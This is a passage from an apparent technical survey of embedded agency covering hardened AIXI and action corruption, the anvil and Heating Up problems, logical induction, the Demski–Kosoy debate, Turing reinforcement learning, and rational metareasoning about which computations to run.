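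Bensinger replies that such evidence does not settle what happens at death, since some human dualists hold that a damaged brain impairs the mind but a destroyed one sets it free. AIXI may also be unable to use the evidence at all. A drunk person may remember both deciding to walk straight and swerving, but AIXI's history has only one entry for each action, so it cannot record that AIXI decided on one thing and did another.

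### Recomputing past decisions

Action corruption is interference that makes the action carried out differ from the action the agent computed. Suppose the engineers hold a magnet to the robot's chip, and the robot turns left although its program computed a right turn. AIXI treats the left turn in its history like any other action of its own, so it learns what follows a left turn but nothing about the magnet's effect on its chip. Similarly, if someone briefly took the controller from Alexei, the player outside the video game, the record would contain some bad moves, but those moves would not be evidence about the rules of the game.

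Wyeth describes a variant that he and Hutter devised to deal with this. He calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. It ignores the actions in its history and uses the percepts alone to work out what it would have done. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with ties broken in some fixed way so that it always gives a single action. On turn $t$, the agent computes

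$$a^*_k=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{k-1}e_{k-1})\quad\text{for } k=1,\ldots,t,$$

starting from the empty history, and takes $a^*_t$ as its next action. By turn 1,000 this takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a single decision.

If the robot can see itself, the agent can compare the turn it perceives with the turn it has recomputed. When the two differ, something must have intervened between the decision and the movement. The agent counts everything after the decision as part of the environment, so it can learn that a magnet on the chip makes turns go wrong the same way it learns that a wet floor makes wheels slip.

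To make this precise, let $f(a'\mid a,h)$ be the probability that the robot carries out $a'$ when the agent has computed $a$ after history $h$. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy of hardened AIXI. An observer who sees only the robot's movements sees the corrupted policy

$$(f\circ\hat\pi)(a'\mid h)=\sum_a f(a'\mid a,h)\,\hat\pi(a\mid h).$$

Now let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that takes in the computed action, alters it according to $f$, and responds as $\mu$ would to the altered action. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, which means that AIXI already has it among its hypotheses. The theorem is

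$$V^{f\circ\hat\pi}_{\mu}=V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}.$$

When something tampers with its actions, hardened AIXI performs exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would if nothing tampered with its actions and the tampering were part of the environment instead.

The proof relies on the fact that hardened AIXI's decisions depend only on its percepts, so the same percepts lead to the same computed action on both sides of the equation. Then $f$ alters the action with the same probabilities, and $\mu$ responds to the result. Every sequence of percepts and rewards therefore has the same probability on both sides. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent does well, since AIXI may explore too little in $\mu_f$, as it may in any environment.

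### A magnet and two actions

Suppose the robot can turn left or right, and a right turn gives a reward of 1 while a left turn gives 0. The magnet stays on the chip and reverses the agent's choice 90% of the time.

Ordinary AIXI computes "right" every time but turns left nine times out of ten, so its average reward is 0.1 per turn. Its history contains many left turns with no reward and a few right turns with a reward of 1. This confirms that right turns are better, so it keeps computing "right".

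Hardened AIXI can tell that it chose "right" every time and mostly turned left. It might give equal weight to two explanations, one on which the magnet reverses its choices 90% of the time, and one on which the magnet sends the robot left 90% of the time whatever it chooses. Its record can't separate them, because it has never chosen "left" with the magnet on. If it did, it would turn right with probability 0.9 on one explanation and 0.1 on the other. It therefore expects

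$$\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac12\times0.1=0.5$$

from choosing "left" and only 0.1 from choosing "right", so it tries "left". Since the magnet does reverse its choices, it now turns right 90% of the time and earns 0.9 per turn. Ordinary AIXI would earn the same in a game where someone had wired up the two buttons the wrong way round and the wiring worked 90% of the time.

Self-reflective AIXI, Wyeth's design from the last section, predicts the actions in its history and learns that turning right brings reward. It chooses "right" and receives a reward of 0.1. Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to take if it is in control.

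### From harmless tampering to the anvil

In another comment on Bensinger's dialogue, a reader imagined AIXI discovering a computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could check the connection by making some trivial change to the computer, which would do much less damage than dropping an anvil on it. Bensinger replied that AIXI would still regard the computer as a useful tool rather than as itself, and so would be less careful with it. The reader answered that AIXI would at least expect to lose its influence over its rewards if the tool broke.

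Hardened AIXI can reach that conclusion from experience. Suppose that before the engineers give the robot strong arms, they let it study ordinary physics and tamper with its chip in many small ways, using weak magnets, a little heat and brief drops in voltage. The robot finds that its movements depart from its decisions according to a simple rule about what is happening in the chip. Under this rule, more damage causes more interference, and crushing the chip would cause a permanent loss of control.

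A different rule could agree with this one about every test so far but add that crushing the chip does no harm. No harmless test can separate the two. The exception takes extra bits to describe, however, and if it takes 10, the rule with the exception gets only 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Suppose leaving the anvil alone is worth 0.5, and dropping it is worth 0 on the simple rule and at most 1 on the other. The robot then values dropping the anvil at no more than

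$$\frac{1}{1{,}025}\times1\approx0.001,$$

and leaves it alone.

In Bensinger's argument, simplicity counted against the hypothesis that the agent would die, because halting was an extra instruction that the agent didn't need to explain its experience. After the tampering, the agent needs the rule about damage to explain what it has seen, so the claim that it would survive now requires the extra bits. Its belief about the anvil still depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior could favor survival. But the agent now has a reason to fear the anvil, learned without a fatal test.

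The agent believes that the chip connects its decisions to the robot's limbs, but it still does not believe that the chip does its thinking. It protects the chip as a means of controlling the robot.

AIXI can still learn that its decisions matter when nobody is tampering with the chip, even though the chip's physics determines how the robot moves in either case. AIXI has no hypothesis that exactly reproduces its own decisions, so it can make only uncertain predictions from physics about what an undisturbed chip will do. Its recomputed decisions, however, match the robot's movements perfectly when the chip is undisturbed. The hypothesis that its decisions control the robot therefore gains weight for those times and loses weight for the times when the magnet is on.

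For the robot to reach the belief this way, its percepts have to show which action it carried out. The theorem holds even if they don't, but a robot that can't see itself might attribute a reversed turn to some change in the room. The link between the chip's physics and the interference must also be simple. If every kind of damage had its own effect, the robot would learn little from a hundred small tests about what an anvil would do to the chip.

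The machine must also approximate AIXI very closely, because the agent compares what it did with what an ideal agent would have done. A rougher approximation might recompute yesterday's decision with more time, get a better answer, and then treat its own mistake as tampering.

Finally, the agent has to remember its percepts correctly. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* studies agents whose memories the environment can rewrite. It uses a similar check, in which an agent that remembers actions it would never have taken can be sure that the memory is false. But an environment can also cut the memory back to an earlier point, change the last observation there, and let the agent continue. Every remembered action then fits the agent's policy, so the environment can do this repeatedly without the agent noticing. Engineers could therefore teach a robot a great deal about magnets,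 but the robot could not learn from a test in which the magnet also erased its memory of the test.

### Heat and radiation

Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, devised the Heating Up game to show a limitation of AIXI. In the version that Wyeth discusses, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize or try to crack the box open and take them all. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a scrambling function that is easy to compute forwards but extremely slow to undo. The box also has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argues that AIXI can't handle this game because it doesn't model itself as running on hardware, so it can't represent the possibility that thinking longer might make it hot.

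Wyeth is not convinced, because the heat and the ruined prizes both show up in the agent's percepts. If the agent controls which computations it runs, it will learn from ordinary experience that trying to crack the box leaves it with nothing, and it will take the single prize. It can learn this without knowing that the hash and its own thoughts run on the same chip.

Wyeth thinks that an agent that does not control its computations can still learn to predict the heat, but that the game is then unfair. The agent that runs every program of up to 20 bits takes about a billion steps per turn, whichever action it is considering. If that alone sets off the thermometer, the agent may understand why it never gets a prize, but none of its actions can reduce its computation.

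Soares's objection is stronger here. An agent's code affects the world in ways that its chosen actions may not control. He describes another game in which a trader will give the agent goods worth \$100 for goods worth \$1, but only after reading a commitment to the trade in the agent's program. A computable version of AIXI that always runs the same program can't add that commitment, however long it plays. One could let its actions rewrite its program, but after the first change it might no longer be a version of AIXI, and then the theorems about AIXI would not apply.

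Wyeth proposes changing the Heating Up game so that overheating makes the agent take actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict this, because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler example, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave.

Suppose cleaning a room properly is worth 1, spilling the waste is worth 0, and skipping the room is worth 0.5. In one room, radiation makes the robot spill the waste on 80% of its visits. Ordinary AIXI values going in at 1 because it plans to clean the room properly. After 80 spills in 100 visits, it knows that spilling is bad, but it goes in again with the same plan. Hardened AIXI learns that 80% of its decisions to clean this room led to spills, so it values going in at 0.2 and skips the room.

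Self-reflective AIXI also stays out, although it did badly with the magnet. It predicts what it will do in the room from what it has done there before, so it expects to spill the waste 80% of the time, whatever the cause. But both robots learned this by entering the room. A robot that had never been exposed to radiation would first need a harmless dose or some other evidence about its chip.

### Losing and gaining computing power

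An agent can study the loss of computing power fairly safely. It could switch off half its processors for an hour and measure how much worse it performs. It could also simulate a weaker version of itself. A version limited to programs of up to 10 bits takes about a million steps per turn, so the 20-bit agent could simulate about 1,000 of its turns with the computing it normally uses for one.

More computing power is harder to assess in advance. Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how even reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent improves itself and the improved agent does so again, because reflective AIXI already has unlimited computing power. Hardened AIXI might help in a limited way. If a rough approximation of it gained computing power and came to regard its earlier mistakes as corrupted actions, it might conclude that more computing power reduces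 corruption, though nobody has proved that it would.

An agent could also measure how often its weaker versions succeed and extend the trend to stronger ones. The trend might accurately predict how often a stronger version would succeed, but not which decisions it would make, including how it would change itself next. A version that ran programs of up to 30 bits would take about a trillion steps per turn. The 20-bit agent could simulate one of those turns to find out what the larger agent would do, but this would take about 1,000 of its own turns' worth of computing and would mean running the larger agent.

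## Learning what programs do by reasoning about them

An agent that lacks the time or computing power to run a program, such as a larger version of itself, has to predict the output using less computation. People often do this. For example, they can tell that the product of two odd numbers is odd without multiplying them, even if each number has a thousand digits.

Standard probability theory does not help here because it assumes logical omniscience, as the reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* notes. Hacking and others proposed letting an agent disregard an implication until it has proved it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) objects that this leaves open what probabilities the agent should assign before it finds the proof.

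### Beliefs as prices

They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a probability of 0.3 to "B outputs the coast road on problem 1,001", it has to buy or sell shares in that statement at 30 cents. It sets new prices every day.

Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day $n$ it might have published every statement with a proof of at most $n$ characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. A complete record of a program's run can serve as a proof of its output, so the process eventually publishes B's answer to every problem on which B finishes, though this may take a very long time.

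A trader is a strategy that uses the prices so far to set how many shares to buy or sell that day. It has to be efficient, meaning its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Its orders also have to change continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

Let $\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)$ be the price of statement $\phi$ on day $i$, and $T_i(\phi)$ the number of shares the trader buys, with sales counting as negative. Let $W$ be any way of labelling statements true (1) or false (0) that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by day $n$. Judged by $W$, the trader's net worth is

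$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\phi}T_i(\phi)\,\big[W(\phi)-\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)\big].$$

The trader exploits the market if this number has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all such labellings.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader could appear to have lost at most \$4.50 before then. By day 1,000 it is \$500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing.

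A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If "B outputs the coast road" costs 20 cents and "B outputs some other road" costs 30 cents, the trader can buy ten shares of each for \$5. Once the process has published a proof that one of the two must be true, the shares are together worth at least \$10, even if B won't finish running for years.

A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that produces one for any such stream of theorems. The algorithm simulates traders, adding more over time and holding each to a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. The trader's orders change continuously with the price, so if it buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one, it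 does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many prices at once, much as Kakutani's did for reflective oracles.

### A program with three possible answers

Suppose B recommends the coast road, the inland road or the mountain road on every problem, but no single proof shows this for all the problems. Proving it for any one problem requires running B on that problem. The run takes one day for problem 1 and ten times as long for each problem after that, so problem 10 takes a billion days.

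Let $\phi_n$ be the statement that B recommends one of these three roads on problem $n$. Each $\phi_n$ is a theorem, and a reasoner can write it down quickly without running B. For any sequence of theorems that is this easy to write down, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to 1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

A logical inductor therefore comes to price each statement near \$1 by day $n$, however long B's run on problem $n$ will take.

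To see why, suppose the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ fell below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for B's run to finish, collect its dollar, and only then look for another low price. It would never risk more than \$1 and would gain at least a cent each time, so its profit would grow without limit, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

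Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the work of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan often stated results without proof, and Hardy checked them. Once enough of these results had turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof.

The theorem doesn't imply that the inductor can predict which of the three roads B will recommend, but other results constrain its prices for the three possible recommendations. The inductor learns to make these prices add up to about \$1, because B will recommend exactly one road. Similarly, if B outputs "inland road" whenever a weather program outputs "storm", the inductor learns to price "inland road" at least as high as "storm", even if it can't yet run either program.

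If there is no useful clue, the inductor relies on frequencies. Suppose B recommends the coast road on half of all problems, and no efficient method, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can pick out a group of problems with a different long-run share. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom and prove that the price of "coast road" approaches 50 cents. Similarly, if there is no shortcut for predicting remote digits of pi, the inductor gives each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. Savage's bettor wanted to assign probabilities this way, but the axioms of probability did not allow it.

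The inductor can learn about B's running time in the same way. The statement "B finishes problem $n$ within a million steps" is easy to write down, and running B for a million steps settles it. If B always finishes within that limit, the inductor comes to expect this. If B never finishes on any problem and the axioms are too weak to prove it, the inductor can't become certain that B never finishes, but it learns not to expect B to finish within any computable number of steps.

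These results suggest how a weak agent could predict a much stronger one. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) argues that if a powerful agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, a logical inductor with far less computing power can forecast them. Its forecasts could still be wrong, because only running the computation would give certainty.

### What an inductor believes about its own beliefs

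An inductor's prices are the output of a program, so the inductor can also hold beliefs about them. For a sequence of statements of the form "my price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is above 70 cents", the inductor learns to give probabilities near 1 to the true statements and near 0 to the false ones, except when the price is very close to 70 cents.

Close cases matter because some programs do the opposite of what is predicted, like the driver who reads a prediction every morning and takes the other road. Suppose a program takes the coast road on day $n$ exactly when the inductor's price for a share that pays \$1 if it does so is below 50 cents that day. A price clearly below 50 cents would be too low, because the program would take the coast road and the share would pay \$1, while a price clearly above 50 cents would be too high, because the share would pay nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove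 that the price approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. A reflective oracle avoids the same contradiction by answering at random, but the inductor's prices involve no randomness.

The inductor also has beliefs about its later prices. On average, it expects the price of a statement to stay where it is. If "B outputs the coast road" costs 30 cents today, and the inductor expects further thought to move the price to either 90 or 10 cents, it has to think the lower price three times as likely, because

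$$\tfrac14\times0.9+\tfrac34\times0.1=0.3.$$

The inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later price for that statement being above 95 cents, is at least about 0.95. Garrabrant and colleagues call this self-trust. Their theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because an exact one would fail for statements about the later price itself.

The algorithm uses more computing power every day, so an inductor trusts a more powerful stage of itself without knowing what that stage will conclude. This is a partial way to assess greater computing power in advance, but the theorem covers only later stages of the same algorithm and gives the inductor no reason to trust a different procedure such as B. It also concerns the inductor's later beliefs rather than its later choices, so the agent on the island could not use it to work out whether it would swim.

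### What the theorems leave open

The guarantees describe what happens eventually and give no useful limit on how long it takes. They also allow any finite number of mistakes, so they guarantee nothing about any particular day. For example, the series would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to zero. In one respect this is an advantage over Bayes' rule, because a logical inductor can recover from such a mistake, while a hypothesis given a probability of zero under Bayes' rule never can.

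Suppose B recommends crossing the frozen lake on problem 1,001 and one of the three usual roads on every other problem. On day 1,001, an inductor could be almost certain that B will recommend one of the usual roads. It would be wrong but still satisfy every theorem. So the agent that wants to know what B will do on problem 1,001 has good reason to expect the pattern to continue, but no guarantee.

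An inductor's record can look badly calibrated even when its probabilities are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where all the statements in a cluster are true if some remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. If the digit for the cluster of a billion turns out to be even, the reasoner will have given 50% to a billion true statements in a row.

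Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical because it uses resources inefficiently. It also doesn't select which statements to reason about. An agent that has to choose a road by noon needs to work on statements relevant to that choice, and to stop when more thought wouldn't improve the choice enough to justify the time.

The inductor benefits from not choosing its evidence, because the process publishes the same theorems whatever the inductor believes. An inductor that underestimates how often B recommends the coast road receives the same evidence as one that overestimates it. By contrast, the agent that was pessimistic about B never used it, so it missed the evidence that using B would have provided.

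### Learning chess by thinking

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of learning agents, have debated whether a theory of intelligent agents needs logic. Demski thinks reasoning can help an agent in a similar way to prediction. An agent ultimately wants reward, and it could learn from reward alone by keeping the strategies that brought the most. But it gets much more feedback about its predictions, and learning to predict the world seems to help it act well. Similarly, an agent could set itself puzzles and check its answers to improve the thinking it later uses to act.

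Demski's main example is chess. An agent needs some experience to learn the rules, though it might learn them without playing. Once it knows them, he argues, its progress should depend on how long it can think, not on how many physical games it has played. In his 2018 essay, a player considers moving a bishop and imagines the rest of the game, which she loses. She then chooses another move, just as she might after losing a real game that way. Demski describes the imagined game as earlier in "logical time" because the real move depends on its result.

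According to *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, the Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level by playing millions of games against itself in three days, without access to any human strategies. Its designers gave it the rules, so it could work out the result of every move without a human opponent.

Demski's agent can also learn from smaller or simpler versions of its problem, but it has to judge for itself which are similar enough to the real one. The agent faced the same difficulty when it compared rules of thumb with long searches on 40 other kinds of problem. Even a thousand imagined cases can mislead an agent that misjudges how they resemble the real one.

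Kosoy starts from what an agent should achieve and leaves open what happens inside it. She usually measures this by regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. A good agent's regret stays within some limit as it interacts with its environment. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether an agent will get something right on its first try without specifying what it has already experienced. For example, an agent can't know the rules of chess unless they came from its experience or its prior.

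Kosoy agrees that computing is sometimes the bottleneck, and that practice on easy programs could help an agent with harder ones. But she doubts that an agent needs to prove theorems. Her agent would run programs only for a limited time, and she expects any workable method for reasoning about longer runs to have a simpler equivalent without logic. Demski replies that people do estimate the chances that mathematical conjectures are true. He concedes that they can't be using logical induction, which is infeasible, but thinks it at least clarifies what estimating these chances well would mean. Kosoy says that logical induction influenced her too, by moving her towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, though she does not think the logic was the important part.

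Demski and Kosoy also differ on games between agents that can read each other's code. Demski thinks an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma only once can still use tit-for-tat, because it can treat simpler versions of the game as earlier rounds. Kosoy would rather have agents from a population meet in pairs many times, so that they learn from experience how to read code.

She also suggests a game close to Demski's idea. Each player submits a program that can run the other's and must always have a current answer ready. The game stops at a random step, and the current answers count as the players' moves. A program can start with "cooperate" and then copy whatever answer its simulation of the other program gives. If the chance of stopping at each step is small enough, two such programs are in equilibrium. The players move only once, but the steps of the computation serve as repeated rounds.

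### Running a program as an experiment

In Kosoy's proposal, which she calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has access to a computer that counts as part of its environment. Running a program on the computer for a limited time is an action, and the output is an observation. The agent's prior includes the assumption that the computer gives consistent answers. The agent can form hypotheses such as "the coast road floods whenever this program outputs 1", and it chooses which programs to run and when. Kosoy described the idea as half-baked and had not worked out its details.

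Her abstract example of how such an agent could prepare by thinking can be applied to the coast road. Suppose a tide program, $P_1$, correctly predicts when the road floods. It is only 20 bits long but takes a day to run, so its answer arrives too late to be useful. Another program, $P_2$, always gives the same answers within a second but is 1,000 bits long.

If each useful observation rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, the agent needs about 20 observations of the road to identify $P_1$ and about 1,000 to identify $P_2$. But it can find out that $P_1$ and $P_2$ agree without observing the road, by running both on its computer at night. With about 20 observations and roughly 1,000 comparisons on the computer, it can predict floods as well as if it had observed the road 1,000 times.

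Kosoy expects, but has not proved, a general result of this kind, in which the number of physical observations an agent needs depends only on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the mathematical part requires only computing. The example also leaves out the search for $P_2$. There are $2^{1{,}000}$ programs of that length, so the agent would need a way to find a good candidate without trying them all.

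In this framework, running B on problem 1,001 is an ordinary experiment, and the agent can observe B's answer without acting in the outside world. However, the agent sees only the results of the programs it runs. If it is confident that B's answers are worthless, it may never run B, and then nothing will correct that belief. This is the problem of exploration again, although wasting an hour of computing time usually does less harm than driving across thin ice.

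### Facts that no computation contains

An agent that knows the rules of chess can replace physical games with imagined ones because the rules determine the result of every sequence of moves. Alexei, the video game player described by Demski and Garrabrant, can't do this if he doesn't know which game he is playing, because he can't find that out by thinking more.

Logical inductors have the same limitation. Let $\phi$ be the statement "the coast road is under water today", written with a new symbol about which the axioms contain no information. Since the axioms neither prove nor refute $\phi$, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1, and the inductor does not become certain about the road however long it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the final price lies between $C\cdot2^{-k}$ and $1-C\cdot2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the statement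 and $C$ is a positive constant.

A logical inductor can take in a report about the road by treating it as a new axiom, and it remains a logical inductor after the update. In the limit, its predictions of a sequence of observations are at least as good, up to a constant factor, as those of a universal predictor that favors short programs. But it still needs observations to learn about the road. If an agent's map doesn't show that a bridge on the coast road has collapsed, the agent could simulate a million drives and cross the bridge safely in every one.

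Suppose the agent has not yet run B on problem 1,001. It thinks B will recommend the coast road with probability 0.5, the inland road with probability 0.3 and the mountain road with probability 0.2. It thinks these roads are open with probabilities 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, whichever of them B recommends. If B succeeds whenever its road is open, the agent's probability that B will succeed is

$$0.5\times0.4+0.3\times0.9+0.2\times0.7=0.61.$$

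The agent now runs B, which recommends the coast road. B's probability of success falls to 0.4, below A's 0.6, and the agent has learned this without leaving home. Running B again would not change that probability. To find out whether the coast road is open, the agent needs to look at the road or hear from someone who has.

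## Deciding which computation to run

The agent that ran B at home found out which road B recommends, but while it was running B it couldn't drive, run A or check the weather. An agent with limited computing power has to choose which programs to run before it knows what they will output.

Metareasoning is computer scientists' term for reasoning about what to compute. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out much of its theory around 1990 by treating computations as a kind of action. A computation uses resources and, unlike an ordinary action, changes only the agent's beliefs. It is useful if the new beliefs lead the agent to a better ordinary action. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

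### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it runs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) attributes this definition to Russell and Wefald. Write $\mu_a(b)$ for the value the agent expects from action $a$ when its beliefs are $b$. If it starts with computation $c$, goes on for as long as computing is worthwhile, and stops with beliefs $b_N$, then

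$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\mu_a(b_N)-\text{total cost}\big]-\max_a\mu_a(b).$$

The agent runs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

The agent can't easily calculate this, because it would have to consider every way of continuing. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed a one-step approximation, which values each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts:

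$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\mu_a(b')\big]-\max_a\mu_a(b)-\text{cost}(c),$$

where $b'$ stands for the agent's beliefs after it has seen the result of $c$.

Suppose a safe option is worth 0.6, and an uncertain option is worth 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 otherwise. The uncertain option is worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 on average, so without further computation the agent takes the safe one. The agent could run a computation that reveals what the uncertain option is worth, but doing so subtracts 0.05 from whatever it gets. With probability 0.4 the agent would switch and gain 0.2, and otherwise it would stay with the safe option. The computation therefore adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on average, which leaves 0.03 after subtracting the 0.05, so the agent runs it.

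Suppose the agent faces many problems of this kind and believes that the doubtful option is good in only 20% of them. It values the computation at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is less than the cost, so it never runs the computation. If the true figure is 40%, skipping the computation loses the agent 0.03 per problem, or 30 over 1,000 problems, and it never learns that its estimate was too low. If it instead overestimates the figure and so runs the computation, it can correct its estimate from the results, as it did with overestimates of B.

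These values count only the benefit to the current decision, but running a computation also teaches the agent about it, which may help with later problems. Suppose the agent gets its 20% by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, that the doubtful option is good in 40% of problems and that it never is. A single run still loses 0.01 on the current problem. But with probability 0.2 it finds a good option, which proves the first hypothesis, and the agent then gains 0.03 on every later problem. With 100 problems to come, that is worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.03 = 0.6, so the agent should run the computation at least once. If the agent were certain that the figure was 20%, it would have nothing to learn from a run and would never run the computation.

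The same framework can describe whole strategies. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) distinguishes decision strategies by which computations they perform and in what order, depending on the problem and the results so far. Procedures A and B are two such strategies, each a rule for choosing the next computation or stopping. The agent could compare their values if it knew what B's computations tend to reveal.

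One of Russell and Wefald's assumptions limits how far their theory applies here. As Liu (1999) summarises it in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, the agent knows what each action would lead to, but not how good that outcome would be. This fits chess, where a player can see the position after her move but has to work out who is winning. It fits the coast road less well, because the agent may not know whether the road is open.

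### Stopping too soon

The one-step approximation goes wrong when a single result can't change the decision but several together could. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between one option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, and each simulation succeeds at that option's true rate. Suppose each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005.

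At first both options look equally good. A simulated success would raise the estimate for the uncertain option to 5/9, and after a failure the agent would take the other option. The first simulation therefore raises the expected result from 0.5 to

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac59+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\approx0.528,$$

which easily covers its cost. Suppose it succeeds. Another success would only confirm the agent's choice, and a failure would bring the two options level again, so that it wouldn't matter which the agent took. On the one-step approximation, a second simulation is worth nothing before its cost, so the agent stops.

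The best policy at this cost is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This gives an expected result of 0.55 and takes 3.6 simulations on average, which leaves 0.532 after costs. Stopping after one simulation leaves 0.523.

This policy has no upper limit on the number of simulations. Whenever successes and failures are level, they have a 4/9 chance of being level again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues put this chance at 1/3, but the success rates in their example imply 4/9.) About 3 agents in 10,000 are still undecided after 20 simulations. They have then spent 0.1, although knowing the uncertain option's true rate from the start would have been worth only 0.083. They should still carry on, because they can't recover the money and their beliefs are the same as at the start. Hay and colleagues use this example to show that a sensible agent can spend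 more on a decision than the decision is worth.

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. This bound is about 17 here. They also prove that if an agent should compute according to the one-step approximation, it should also compute under the best policy. An agent that uses the approximation may therefore stop too early but never too late.

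Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, conceded that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Their Othello program used the assumption anyway. It soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

### Simulations and slot machines

Hay and colleagues argue that choosing what to simulate only resembles a bandit problem, in which each option is a slot machine. Their reason is that a gambler who tries a bad machine gets a bad result, while simulating a bad option takes the same resources as simulating a good one.

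The agent in the earlier example knows that A succeeds 60% of the time and has a uniform prior on B's success rate. Using B on a real problem lowers expected success by 0.1, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 wouldn't do it. Suppose the agent can instead simulate B for a loss of 0.01 in the same units, and that the simulator responds as the world would. Half the time the simulation succeeds, which raises the estimate for B to 2/3 and makes B the better choice by 1/15. The average gain from simulating is therefore 0.033, which exceeds the loss of 0.01, so the agent runs the simulation even if it cares only about the current problem.

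A gambler also never has to stop, since every pull of the lever may pay out. An agent that simulates gets nothing until it stops and acts. Hay and colleagues prove that, for an agent comparing a sure payoff of $\lambda$ with one option like B, the best policy runs at most

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c}-3$$

simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each. With $\lambda=0.6$ and $c=0.001$, the limit is 237.

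Simulations also have no equivalent of the Gittins index, which rates each option on its own. Hay and colleagues show this with a three-option example. The first option is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. The agent can give up 0.2 to learn the exact value of either uncertain option.

| Value of the known option | Act at once | Look into the ±1.5 option first | Look into the 1.75-or-0.25 option first |
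|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 |

If the known option is worth 0, the agent should first examine the option worth either 1.5 or −1.5. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should first examine the option worth either 1.75 or 0.25, because it has a good fallback if that option turns out badly. A computation's value depends on the agent's other options, so the agent can't assess an untried computation in isolation and save the result for later.

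### Tests on random problems and on Go

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise between the one-step approximation and the best policy. Under their "blinkered" rule, the agent considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time, so it can solve a separate small problem for each option.

The blinkered rule did significantly better than all the others in tests on random problems with 25 options, run over 1,000 trials and a wide range of simulation costs. Each rule was scored on how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the cost of its simulations. The one-step rule stopped improving as the cost per simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1, a standard bandit rule, did worse than the blinkered rule even with a good stopping rule added. In another test, with fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000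 simulations, UCB1 was always considerably worse than rules based on the value of information.

In the first test, the blinkered rule's prior was the same distribution of success rates that generated the problems. Because that prior was correct, the test doesn't show how the rule would perform with a badly pessimistic one.

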